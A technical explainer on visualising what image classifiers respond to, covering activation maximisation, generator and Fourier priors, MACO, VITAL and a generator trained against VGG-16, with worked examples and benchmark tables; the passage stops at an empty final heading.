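# Visualising what image classifiers respond to with generative decoders, and what the pictures show about decision rules

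## Preferred inputs, generators and decision rules

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as dog breeds or kinds of furniture. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it computes with, until the right class tends to score highest on labelled photographs. Nobody writes down what a picture of a dog has to contain, so even the engineers who trained it may not know which parts of a picture produce the score.

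Feature visualisation is one way to find out what a classifier responds to. A researcher picks a class and searches for an image that the trained classifier scores very highly for that class. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this search as activation maximisation. The resulting image is called a preferred input. Many later versions use a second network, an image generator, to produce it. The results look much more like photographs but are harder to interpret, because some of what appears in them may come from the generator. Even if everything in the image came from the classifier, it would be only one high-scoring image and might reveal little about how the classifier decides on ordinary photographs.

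### From pixels to logits

A colour image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course, work through a tiny case: an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant called the bias. For dog the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the bias is 3.2, which gives

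1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

Cat comes out at −96.8 and ship at 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which omits the bias), so the answer is dog.

A deep classifier stacks many layers of this kind, with a non-linear step between them such as setting negative numbers to zero. Any single number computed along the way can serve as the target of a visualisation, and so can a channel, the grid of numbers that results from applying one small filter all over the image. Both go by the name of unit. The last layer yields one number per class, and these class scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

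P(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k)), where s(c) is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes k.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit stays at 2 and the others fall to −1 and −2, the first class's probability rises to 0.94.

A search for an image with a high class probability can succeed by suppressing the other classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the logit for that reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less striking. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also favours logits, but offers another possible explanation, that the softmax is harder to optimise through. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that an image that maximises the logit for hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to raise the logit for impala too, so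 it need not show what sets hartebeests apart. They favour the logarithm of the probability, which rewards a high target score and penalises high scores for other classes.

### What the gradient tells the search

The gradient of a score with respect to the image has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the score would change if that number increased slightly. In the four-pixel classifier, each score's gradient is its list of weights. The second pixel has a weight of 1.3 for the dog score and −0.5 for the cat score, so brightening it by one raises the dog score by 1.3 and lowers the cat score by 0.5.

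In a deep network the list differs from image to image. Simonyan and colleagues treat the network as approximately linear in the neighbourhood of a given image I₀,

s(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where w is the gradient at I₀. Its largest entries, positive or negative, mark the pixels where the smallest change would affect the score most. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes w in one backward pass through the layers. During training the images stay as they are and the weights move. In a visualisation the classifier's weights stay as they are and something else moves.

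Because the approximation holds only near the current image, the search takes small steps. It computes the gradient, changes the image a little in that direction, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as replacing the image x with x + η ∂f/∂x, where f is the activation of the chosen unit and η sets the step size. The search climbs to a local peak, which may not be the highest.

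### Three things to vary while the classifier stays fixed

Write s(x) for the logit or unit under study, and R for a penalty on results the researcher wants to avoid. The simplest search changes the pixels themselves:

maximise over x: s(x) − R(x).

Simonyan and colleagues penalised extreme pixel values with the term λ‖x‖². Without any penalty, the result is usually a fooling image, a noise-like pattern that scores highly but resembles no recognisable object.

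The second kind of search puts a generator G in front of the classifier. A generator turns a short vector of numbers, the code z, into an image G(z), and the search changes only the code:

maximise over z: s(G(z)) − R(z).

The gradient passes back through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. Neither network's weights change. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used this method with a default code of 4,096 numbers, whereas a 227 × 227 colour image has 154,587. Adjusting one number in the code changes many pixels together, which favours coherent shapes over speckle. Searching through the code also limits the results to images that the generator can produce.

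The remaining option is coupled training, which changes the generator's weights θ:

maximise over θ: s(G(z; θ)) − R(θ).

*Towards a Better Understanding of Deep Neural Networks Representations* (Despraz, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) trained a generator for a single target class in this way. A single generator can also serve every class if the class label c replaces the code as its input. Training then minimises the average of −log P(c | G(c; θ)) over randomly drawn classes. *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (Karagounis, 2024) adopted this scheme.

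Karagounis computes gradients through the two networks as a whole but updates only the generator, so the term "joint" tuning can be misleading. Despraz and colleagues likewise backpropagate through the entire coupled network while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The classifier must stay fixed because training could otherwise succeed by changing it to give high scores to whatever the generator happened to draw. The final picture would then show what a different network responds to, rather than the one under study.

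### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

Generators can come from autoencoders as well as from coupled training. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Afterwards, the decoder can work alone as a generator. In a denoising autoencoder, the encoder receives an image with added noise, and the decoder has to restore the clean image.

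A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an image is a real training photograph or was made by the generator. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs. Despraz and colleagues and Karagounis both call their classifier a "discriminator", but it sorts images into classes instead of judging whether they are real, and its weights stay fixed.

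A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, often guided by a text prompt. Latent diffusion models denoise a compressed code, which a decoder then turns into pixels. A search for preferred inputs can adjust either the prompt or the code. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps the classifier and the diffusion model frozen and optimises a prompt until the resulting image activates the chosen unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside a diffusion model itself by optimising a compressed code and decoding the result.

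### What a prior adds

A prior is whatever makes some images likelier results than others regardless of the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues, in the 2019 survey, make this precise by splitting the joint probability of an image x and a class y:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The classifier supplies p(y | x), and the prior is p(x). Each step of the search pushes the image towards a higher class probability and towards greater plausibility, with optional noise for variety. Searching without a prior amounts to treating all images as equally likely, including television static. A penalty on extreme pixel values corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on a plain grey or average image. A pretrained generator is a far stronger prior because it rules out any image it cannot produce. A generator trained from random weights against the classifier uses no photographs, but its architecture still makes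 some images easier to produce than others.

Most designers of priors try to add as little bias of their own as possible. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) identifies the independently trained generator as the exception. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from no regularisation to a search through real photographs. Methods closer to the photographic end produce more realistic pictures but carry a greater risk of misleading correlations.

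A formula from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how such a correlation gets through. They ask for the distribution of images q that stays as close as possible to natural images p while reaching a required average score. The answer is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where a larger β gives the classifier more say. Suppose that nine in ten photographs of dogs in p have snow in the background, and take a classifier whose dog score ignores snow completely. A snowy and a snowless picture of the same dog get the same score, so the exponential multiplies both by the same factor and the ratio stays nine to one. Nine in ten of the visualised dogs will stand in snow, however large β is, and none of that snow comes from the classifier.

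Zhou and colleagues count a visualisation as faithful if it activates the unit strongly, and the snowy dogs would meet that definition. Faithfulness is more usefully defined as how far a picture reflects the classifier rather than the method that produced it, and the snow fails that test. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues conceded that with a powerful prior it is unclear whether a given feature comes from the prior or the network. They defended the generator by reporting that it can also draw blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images. This is reassuring about its range, but a generator that can draw odd images may still produce typical ones much more readily.

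### Why a preferred input is not a decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a decision rule as the relationship between a network's input and its output. The rule covers how the network classifies every image and which changes to an image would change the answer. In the paper's toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons, and each shape always appeared in the same two corners of the training images. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, counting white pixels, or going by position. Test images from the same source cannot show which rule the network uses. The researchers had to move the shapes to discover that it had learned position.

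A preferred input can likewise be consistent with more than one decision rule. For example, a classifier might measure two features, dog and snow, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and assign an image to a class when its score exceeds 1.5. The score could be dog + 2·snow (rule A) or 2·dog + snow (rule B).

| Image | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, rejected | 0, rejected |
| Dog without snow | 1, rejected | 2, accepted |
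| Snow without dog | 2, accepted | 1, rejected |
| Dog in snow | 3, accepted | 3, accepted |

Activation maximisation returns a dog in snow for both A and B, yet A rejects a dog on a lawn and accepts an empty ski slope, while B does the reverse. Any rule that adds up the two features with positive weights peaks at the same image, even if snow has a hundredth of the dog's weight. The picture therefore shows that snow raises the score, but not whether snow ever changes the decision. The gradients differ (1 for dog and 2 for snow under A, the reverse under B), but the finished picture does not record them. Removing the snow and checking whether the answer changes does distinguish the rules. A minimally edited image on which the answer changes is called a counterfactual image.

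Real classifiers can behave like rule A. For an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. Snow is a spurious feature here because it accompanies the wolf class in the training images and raises that class's score without being part of the animal. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, including a misclassified wolf without snow and a misclassified husky with it. Only 12 of the 27 mentioned snow as a possible cause.

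Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that a synthesised image is better than a photograph for showing what a network responds to. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, they wrote, nobody can tell whether the grass matters, but if an image synthesised for the lawn-mower class contains grass, one can be more confident that the network has learned to use it. The argument is strong when the generator could as easily have drawn the mower on concrete. It is weaker the more the generator tends to draw grass regardless of the classifier, and it addresses only whether grass matters, not how much.

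In the extreme case, the generator can draw only dogs in snow. Code search then returns a dog in snow for both rule A and rule B, so it cannot show how they differ. It would return the same picture for a rule that scores 3·dog − snow, even though snow counts against the class under that rule. Coupled training could remove that limit on the generator, and the snow could then disappear for this last rule. It would stay for A and B, because a dog in snow gives both their highest scores.

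## Optimising the pixels directly

A search that changes the pixels themselves involves no generator, so nothing in its pictures can come from one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed it as an alternative to collecting the training images that activate a unit most. With such a collection, a researcher still has to decide how many images to keep, and it is hard to tell what they share or which part of each one matters. Erhan and colleagues searched all possible images instead:

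maximise over x: h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h is the unit's total input before its non-linear step, and the norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing the norm stops the search from raising h just by increasing the contrast. The search started from random pixels. It took a step along the gradient, rescaled the image to the average norm in the dataset, and repeated these two steps until h stopped rising.

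The networks had learned from unlabelled images, either 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, since a unit's activation can have many peaks as the pixels vary. The starts no longer converged on one pattern when the patches were 20 × 20 pixels, and Erhan and colleagues doubted that a simple picture of each unit would exist for larger images.

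Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless applied the search to much larger images, using a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labelled classes. They replaced the fixed norm with their penalty on extreme pixel values and maximised s(x) − λ‖x‖². The score s is the logit, so lowering the scores of other classes does not increase it. The search started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image because that average was subtracted from the classifier's inputs. The researchers added the average back at the end.

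The four-pixel classifier shows what the penalty does. Its dog score is w · x + b with weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the objective peaks where w − 2λx = 0, or x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.01, the preferred input is 75, 65, 105 and 0. Halving λ doubles every value, which changes only the contrast. The dog score does not depend on the fourth pixel, so its value of 0 comes entirely from the penalty, which is a mild prior but still determines whatever the classifier does not.

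### Why the search ends in fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the experiment to see how confident a classifier would be about such pictures. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class's probability until AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, gave that class a probability of 99.99%. The images were still mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made them easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

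Their explanation is that a classifier models only p(y | x), which only requires drawing boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part of it that photographs occupy, and an image deep inside the region can score very highly without resembling any photograph.

Such images are easy to find because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that changing any one of the 154,587 numbers in a 227 × 227 colour image by one brightness level out of 255 changes the logit by 0.001. If the logit is roughly linear nearby, changing every number by one level in whichever direction raises the logit adds about 155 to it, and no viewer would notice the difference.

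Fooling images still carry information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also made images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They used an encoding that favours regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 88%. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, agreed on the top label for about 64% of such images, so the patterns were often not specific to one network.

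Many of these images repeated one element many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell, but only slightly. The repetition therefore comes partly from the classifier, which scores a class higher when a feature appears more times. A method that removes the copies makes a clearer picture but hides the effect of repetition on the score.

### Penalties, transformations and Fourier waves

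*Feature Visualization* traces some of the noise to the classifier's architecture. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the search copies them into the image. These patterns are high-frequency, meaning brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, for example by penalising total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same norm, so the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues is the same for both, but their total variations are 3 and 1. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, a problem partly avoided by using a bilateral filter, which blurs the image while preserving edges.

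Another remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the transformations can build up. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. A shift of one pixel turns the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, so a fine pattern that raises the score at one step may lower it at the next, while a dog's ear raises it at both. However, the search also discards anything that depends on exact position. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons classified them by position, and large enough random shifts would average out any sign of that rule.

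The third remedy changes how the search describes the image. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The search then adjusts a set of coefficients z, and the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels and w multiplies each coefficient by a fixed weight that shrinks as frequency rises. The weight counts twice in plain gradient ascent, once when the gradient reaches z and once when z becomes an image, so a step changes each wave in proportion to w². If w is one over the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly. *Feature Visualization* treats colours in a similar way, using correlations between colour channels measured on the training photographs.

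This rewriting changes which peak the search is likely to reach, but not which images are possible or where the peaks are. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it also acted as a regulariser or only sped up the search. Their images kept improving as they ran ordinary ascent for longer, which suggests that it only sped up the search. But the rewriting still seemed to reduce the noise when they used it without any other remedies.

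A cleaner picture can also mislead by making a unit's response seem more specific than it is. For one unit of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the results had no eyes, but all had fur. Photographs supported the broader interpretation that the unit responds to fur-like patterns, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

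### Fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier method worked less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The resulting pictures had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs do. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* gives a more favourable account, showing recognisable ladybirds and pineapples from three convolutional networks and a transformer. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, however, and the comparison was only by eye.

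Magnitude Constrained Optimization, or MACO, takes the magnitudes out of the search. It writes each coefficient as r·exp(iφ), with magnitude r and phase φ, sets r to the average magnitude of that wave across ImageNet, and changes only the phases:

maximise over φ: the average of s(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)))) over random transformations τ.

Fel and colleagues left the phases free to change because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. Its constraint is a stricter version of the one Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. They fixed the image's total energy, the sum of its squared pixel values, whereas MACO fixes the energy at each frequency, which also fixes the total.

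The benchmark used 500 visualisations, each for a different ImageNet class, from two transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and a convolutional network (ResNetV2). It compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over plain pixels under random transformations. The first measure was the distance between a picture and photographs of its class in the network's internal representation. The second was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of pictures with a set of photographs. The third was how often six other classifiers assigned the picture to the intended class, averaged here over the six.

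| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class photographs (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Intended class on other classifiers | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

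The result on other classifiers is the most persuasive, because the gain in FID is small, and almost zero on ResNetV2. Images score better on the first two measures when they are closer to photographs, whatever the source of that closeness. Fel and colleagues left trained generators out of the comparison because images from them would inevitably score better on both. They also object to such generators because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's.

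Their own method shows the same tension on a smaller scale. When they removed the crops and the noise on FlexiViT, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7 while FID worsened from 208 to 325, so the classifier gave higher scores to the less natural pictures. Fixing the magnitudes also gives every MACO picture the average ImageNet spectrum, so none can match a clear sky, which has hardly any energy in its fine waves, or a close-up of a wire fence, which has a great deal. Fel and colleagues accept that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to expose a spurious feature, and that such an image would score worse on their metrics.

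### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, suppress the noise without fixing any magnitudes. They build the image from layers of increasing resolution, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, enlarge each layer to full size and add them:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r)),

where P_r is the layer of r × r pixels and tanh keeps the result within the valid range. The search changes all the layers together. A change to the single-pixel layer brightens or darkens all 50,176 pixels of the image, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. Pixel gradients that agree add up, and gradients that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel out. Coarse structure therefore grows quickly. The finest layer could draw any noise pattern by itself, so the method excludes no image and, like the Fourier rewriting, only makes some easier to reach.

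Fort and Whitaker optimised images against CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. The score was therefore the similarity between the image and a written prompt instead of a class logit. They ran 100 steps against three versions of CLIP, with 32 noisy and shifted copies of the image at each step. Their evidence is mainly examples, such as four separate runs that all produced an image of an Icelandic eruption. They also compared three variants of the method. Plain pixel ascent gave noise, using transformations and several models gave partial structure, and the layers made the picture coherent. The only numerical check was of the power spectrum, the energy at each frequency, which fell with a slope of about −2 on logarithmic axes, as it does for natural photographs.

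A picture whose spectrum has the right slope can still misrepresent what CLIP responds to. CLIP's score rises when an image spells out the prompt in letters, so they added the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight to keep writing out of the pictures. This made the eruptions look better, but it also removed letters that would have shown a researcher one of the things CLIP responds to.

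All these remedies, from the smoothness penalty to the stack of resolutions, are priors, but they are weaker than a trained generator because they contain almost no information about objects. Even the average strength of a wave across ImageNet contains no information about how often dogs stand in snow, so using it does not push the search towards adding snow that the classifier ignores.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising a score

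*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) returns to using photographs of the class in the search. It looks for an image whose activations in each channel, at several layers, have the same distribution as those of real photographs, rather than one that maximises the unit. For each class, it uses 50 random training images with that label.

The comparison matches values by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 5, 1 and 9 at four positions in the generated image. The researchers sort the channel's values for each reference photograph and average them rank by rank, which might give 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each generated value's target is the reference value of the same rank, so the targets are 0, 2, 1 and 3. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 11.25, and its gradient mainly pulls the 9 down towards 3. A picture with ten dog faces produces too many high values in a channel that responds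 to faces, so the search removes the extra faces. However, sorting discards the positions, and Görgün and colleagues report that the method still renders complex spatial arrangements poorly.

The pictures were tested on the network that produced them and on CLIP, which had to pick the right class name. The table gives the share of correct answers for the convolutional network ResNet50 and the large transformer ViT-L-32. DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximises the logit and also matches feature statistics.

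| Source of the pictures | ResNet50, own answer | ResNet50, CLIP's answer | ViT-L-32, own answer | ViT-L-32, CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier benchmark, in which other classifiers recognised most MACO pictures. Here ResNet50 fails to recognise 70% of the MACO pictures made for it. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and optimisers. MACO also optimises the classifier's score on crops, whereas the test scores the whole picture, which may account for part of the drop. A ranking of these methods depends heavily on settings.

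VITAL's own score of 99.9% follows almost directly from its design. ResNet50 ends by averaging each channel over all positions and taking a weighted sum, so an image that matched the references perfectly in the last block would receive exactly their average logits. The supplement to *VITAL* reports a close match: ResNet50 gives the tiger picture 86.1% for tiger and 13.8% for tiger cat, against 86.3% and 13.6% for photographs. The method produces a typical image of the class as the network's layers represent it, rather than the input that most strongly activates the class.

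In another experiment in the supplement, the researchers contaminated the reference photographs with 5, 10 or 20 images from other classes. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively, while ResNet50 still recognised at least 99.8% of them. The classifier was the same throughout, so the change in the pictures came from the photographs.

For class pictures, the standard version of VITAL does not use the logit. Suppose two classifiers measure dog and snow in the same way and differ only in the last layer, where one uses dog + 2·snow and the other 2·dog + snow, as in the toy example. With the same reference photographs, VITAL produces the same picture for both. It also produces that picture for 3·dog − snow, although plain pixel ascent would favour removing the snow under that rule. The prior is still more limited than a trained generator's,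 because the photographs affect the picture only through the classifier's own channels, and snow can enter only if some channel responds to it. But the photographs come from the class under study and include its usual backgrounds.

Görgün and colleagues partly address this. For units inside the network, they multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much the activation contributes to the target. This removes features that merely accompany the target, such as the grass around a bird's beak. When they applied the scores to the class agaric, a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap remained. The supplement to *VITAL* describes the choice of whether to use the scores as a trade-off between pictures that people find easier to understand and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. The main results for classes do not use relevance scores.

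### Starting from a photograph

A search can also borrow its realism from a single image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever in it activates the chosen unit:

maximise over x: s(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖,

where a(x) stands for the activations at an early layer of the same network. The search applies the same random crops and noise to both images. If λ is too small, new features spread over the whole picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. Measuring the distance in pixels gives only faint patterns, and measuring it at a late layer lets distortions in.

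Because the result stays close to one photograph, it can help to explain a particular mistake. When a classifier had labelled a barber shop as a truck, raising the truck score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. But the same procedure can suggest a resemblance that the classifier never detected. When the researchers edited a photograph of an iguana to raise the scores it had suppressed most, including the one for school bus, parts of a bus appeared. An area that stays the same is also ambiguous, since it may be irrelevant or may already suit the unit perfectly. *Feature Accentuation* therefore combines the edited picture with a map of the regions that contributed to the original score, and shows the changes only in those regions.

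## Training a generator against a fixed VGG-16

Searching directly over pixels requires penalties, random transformations or a fixed spectrum to keep noise out of the pictures. Despraz and colleagues instead relied mostly on a generator to suppress noise. They trained it against VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 16 layers of weights, one class at a time, and published pictures for all 1,000 classes.

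The generator's input is a vector of 3,200 numbers that does not encode any photograph. For each entry, the first layer takes a constant, applies random noise to it and multiplies the result by a trained weight:

f_i = α_i · ε(f_i⁰),

where f_i⁰ is the constant, ε stands for the noise and α_i is the weight. The network arranges the 3,200 results as a grid of 5 × 5 positions with 128 channels. It then repeatedly doubles the grid's width and height, with two convolutions after each doubling. A convolution computes each new value from a small neighbourhood of old ones, using the same weights at every position. A last convolution reduces the channels to three, for red, green and blue, and the resulting image goes into VGG-16.

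Training adjusts the generator to reduce a loss computed from VGG-16's class scores. The noise changes at every step, so the generator has to keep the loss low for many noisy versions of the vector.

### The three terms of the loss

For a target class c, the loss is

loss = −a(c) + λ Σ a(k) + R,

where a is the activation of a class and the sum runs over the other 999 classes. The first term falls as the target's activation rises. The second adds λ for every unit of activation in another class, though Despraz and colleagues do not report the value of λ. R is a regulariser, a penalty that limits either the colours or the code, depending on the version of the generator.

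Despraz and colleagues replaced VGG-16's final softmax with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, so that a(k) = max(0, s(k)). Suppose the target is tench, a freshwater fish, and its logit is 12. Another fish has a logit of 5, the remaining 998 classes have −3 each, and λ is 0.1. With raw logits, the second term would be 0.1 × (5 − 2,994) = −298.9, which would far outweigh the −12 from the target. Lowering the 998 classes from −3 to −4 would reduce the loss by another 99.8, and the generator could keep lowering them without making the picture look any more like a tench. With ReLUs, the second term is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and lowering a logit that is already negative changes nothing. Once every other class is at zero or below, only a higher tench score or a smaller penalty R can reduce the loss.

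Keeping the softmax would have caused a different problem. The slope of a probability P with respect to its own logit is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only 0.001 when P is 0.999, so a generator that had reached 99.9% would have almost no gradient. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for any positive logit but 0 for a negative one, so a target that starts below zero gives the generator no gradient. Despraz and colleagues therefore note that the target's activation has to stay above zero throughout training.

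The second term discourages features that raise the scores of many classes, but it does not eliminate them. Suppose a baby adds 3 to the logits of both crib and cradle, both logits are positive, and no other logit changes. Drawing a baby in the cradle picture changes the loss by −3 + 3λ, which lowers it for any λ below 1. The same holds for the crib picture, so both could contain a baby even if babies did not help VGG-16 tell cribs from cradles.

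### Random weights and a decoder trained on dogs

Despraz and colleagues built two versions of the generator. The first started from random weights, and training against VGG-16 adjusted all of them. The second was the decoder of a denoising autoencoder trained on ImageNet's dog photographs. They froze every layer of this decoder except the first, so training against VGG-16 changed only the α values.

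| | Random generator | Dog-trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Values adjusted | 5,240,841 | 3,200 |
| Starting vector | all ones | all zeros |
| Noise | added, standard deviation 2 | multiplied, standard deviation 0.05 around 1 |
| Regulariser R | 0.01 × (\|γ₁\| + \|γ₂\| + \|γ₃\|) | 0.1 × √(Σ α_i²) |
| Optimiser | AdaMax | stochastic gradient descent |

Here γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are the weights of the three colour channels in the finished image.

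Only the version with the random generator is coupled training in the full sense. The second version, with the dog-trained decoder, is in effect a code search, because the α values set the code and everything after them stays fixed. Nguyen and colleagues developed a similar search in parallel, with a more realistic generator. The two versions also differ greatly in how much freedom they have to shape the image. VGG-16 takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The random generator has about 35 adjustable values for each of those numbers, while the dog-trained decoder has about one for every 47.

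The random generator's pictures usually showed the main features of the class clearly. They contained varied shapes and textures like those in photographs, although the generator had never processed a photograph. But the colours were often unrealistic, and a typical pattern of the class tended to repeat over the whole image.

Despraz and colleagues attribute the repetition partly to the heavy noise, which they needed to get visually interesting results. The noise could have this effect because convolutions use the same weights everywhere, so the generator has to rely mostly on the entries of the code to make one part of the image different from another. Each entry starts at 1 and receives noise with a standard deviation of 2, so the noise is usually larger than the signal. The weight α_i multiplies both, so training cannot improve the ratio of signal to noise in that layer. A texture that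 covers the whole image does not depend on this unreliable information about position. VGG-16 may also contribute to the repetition, since extra copies of a feature can raise a classifier's confidence, as they did in the fooling images made for AlexNet.

The strong colours are easier to explain, because the penalty on them is small. Raising all three channel weights by 10 adds a penalty of only 0.3, so the change lowers the overall loss if it raises the target's logit by more than 0.3.

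The dog-trained decoder gave more realistic colours and more structure, and many of its pictures were easy to match to their classes. They were also blurry, which Despraz and colleagues attributed to training the autoencoder to minimise the mean squared difference between the original and restored images. Suppose a hair is equally likely to fall on either of two neighbouring pixels, with a value of 1 where it falls and 0 elsewhere. A decoder that draws a sharp hair on one of them is exactly right half the time and wrong by 1 at both pixels the other half, so its squared error averages 0.5 per pixel. Drawing both pixels at 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 per pixel every time, so the training favours a grey smear over a sharp hair that may be in the wrong place.

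Besides being pretrained, the dog-trained decoder had much weaker noise than the random generator, as well as a different penalty and optimiser. The weaker noise alone might explain some of the better spatial structure, since it leaves information about position nearly intact. Testing a random generator with noise of 0.05 would have helped to separate the effects of pretraining and noise, but Despraz and colleagues report that their random generator needed the heavy noise.

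### What the generators add to the pictures

Despraz and colleagues conclude that complex structure can arise without any photographs, "simply by minimizing a well chosen loss function". The loss cannot be the whole explanation, because optimising the pixels directly with a similar objective produces mostly noise. The random generator has enough adjustable values to produce noise too, but its layers favour large smooth shapes. Each block of pixels grows from one position in the 5 × 5 grid, and repeated doubling copies each value to its neighbours before the convolutions refine it. Smooth shapes therefore take much less adjustment than independent changes from pixel to pixel.

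This architecture can explain why the pictures are smooth and helps explain why they repeat, but it contains no information about fish or fingers. If the random generator produces a recognisable hand, the information about what a hand looks like must have come through VGG-16's gradients.

That inference is weaker for the dog-trained decoder. Despraz and colleagues say that it could draw patterns it had never processed, because its training images all came from dog classes. But photographs of dogs also show other things, and they chose these photographs partly for their variety of contexts and locations. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, marked the human faces in ImageNet and found at least one in 17% of the images. Their examples include a photograph from the husky class. A decoder trained on such pictures could have learned to draw skin, hands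 and furniture before anyone connected it to VGG-16.

### Babies, legs and fingers

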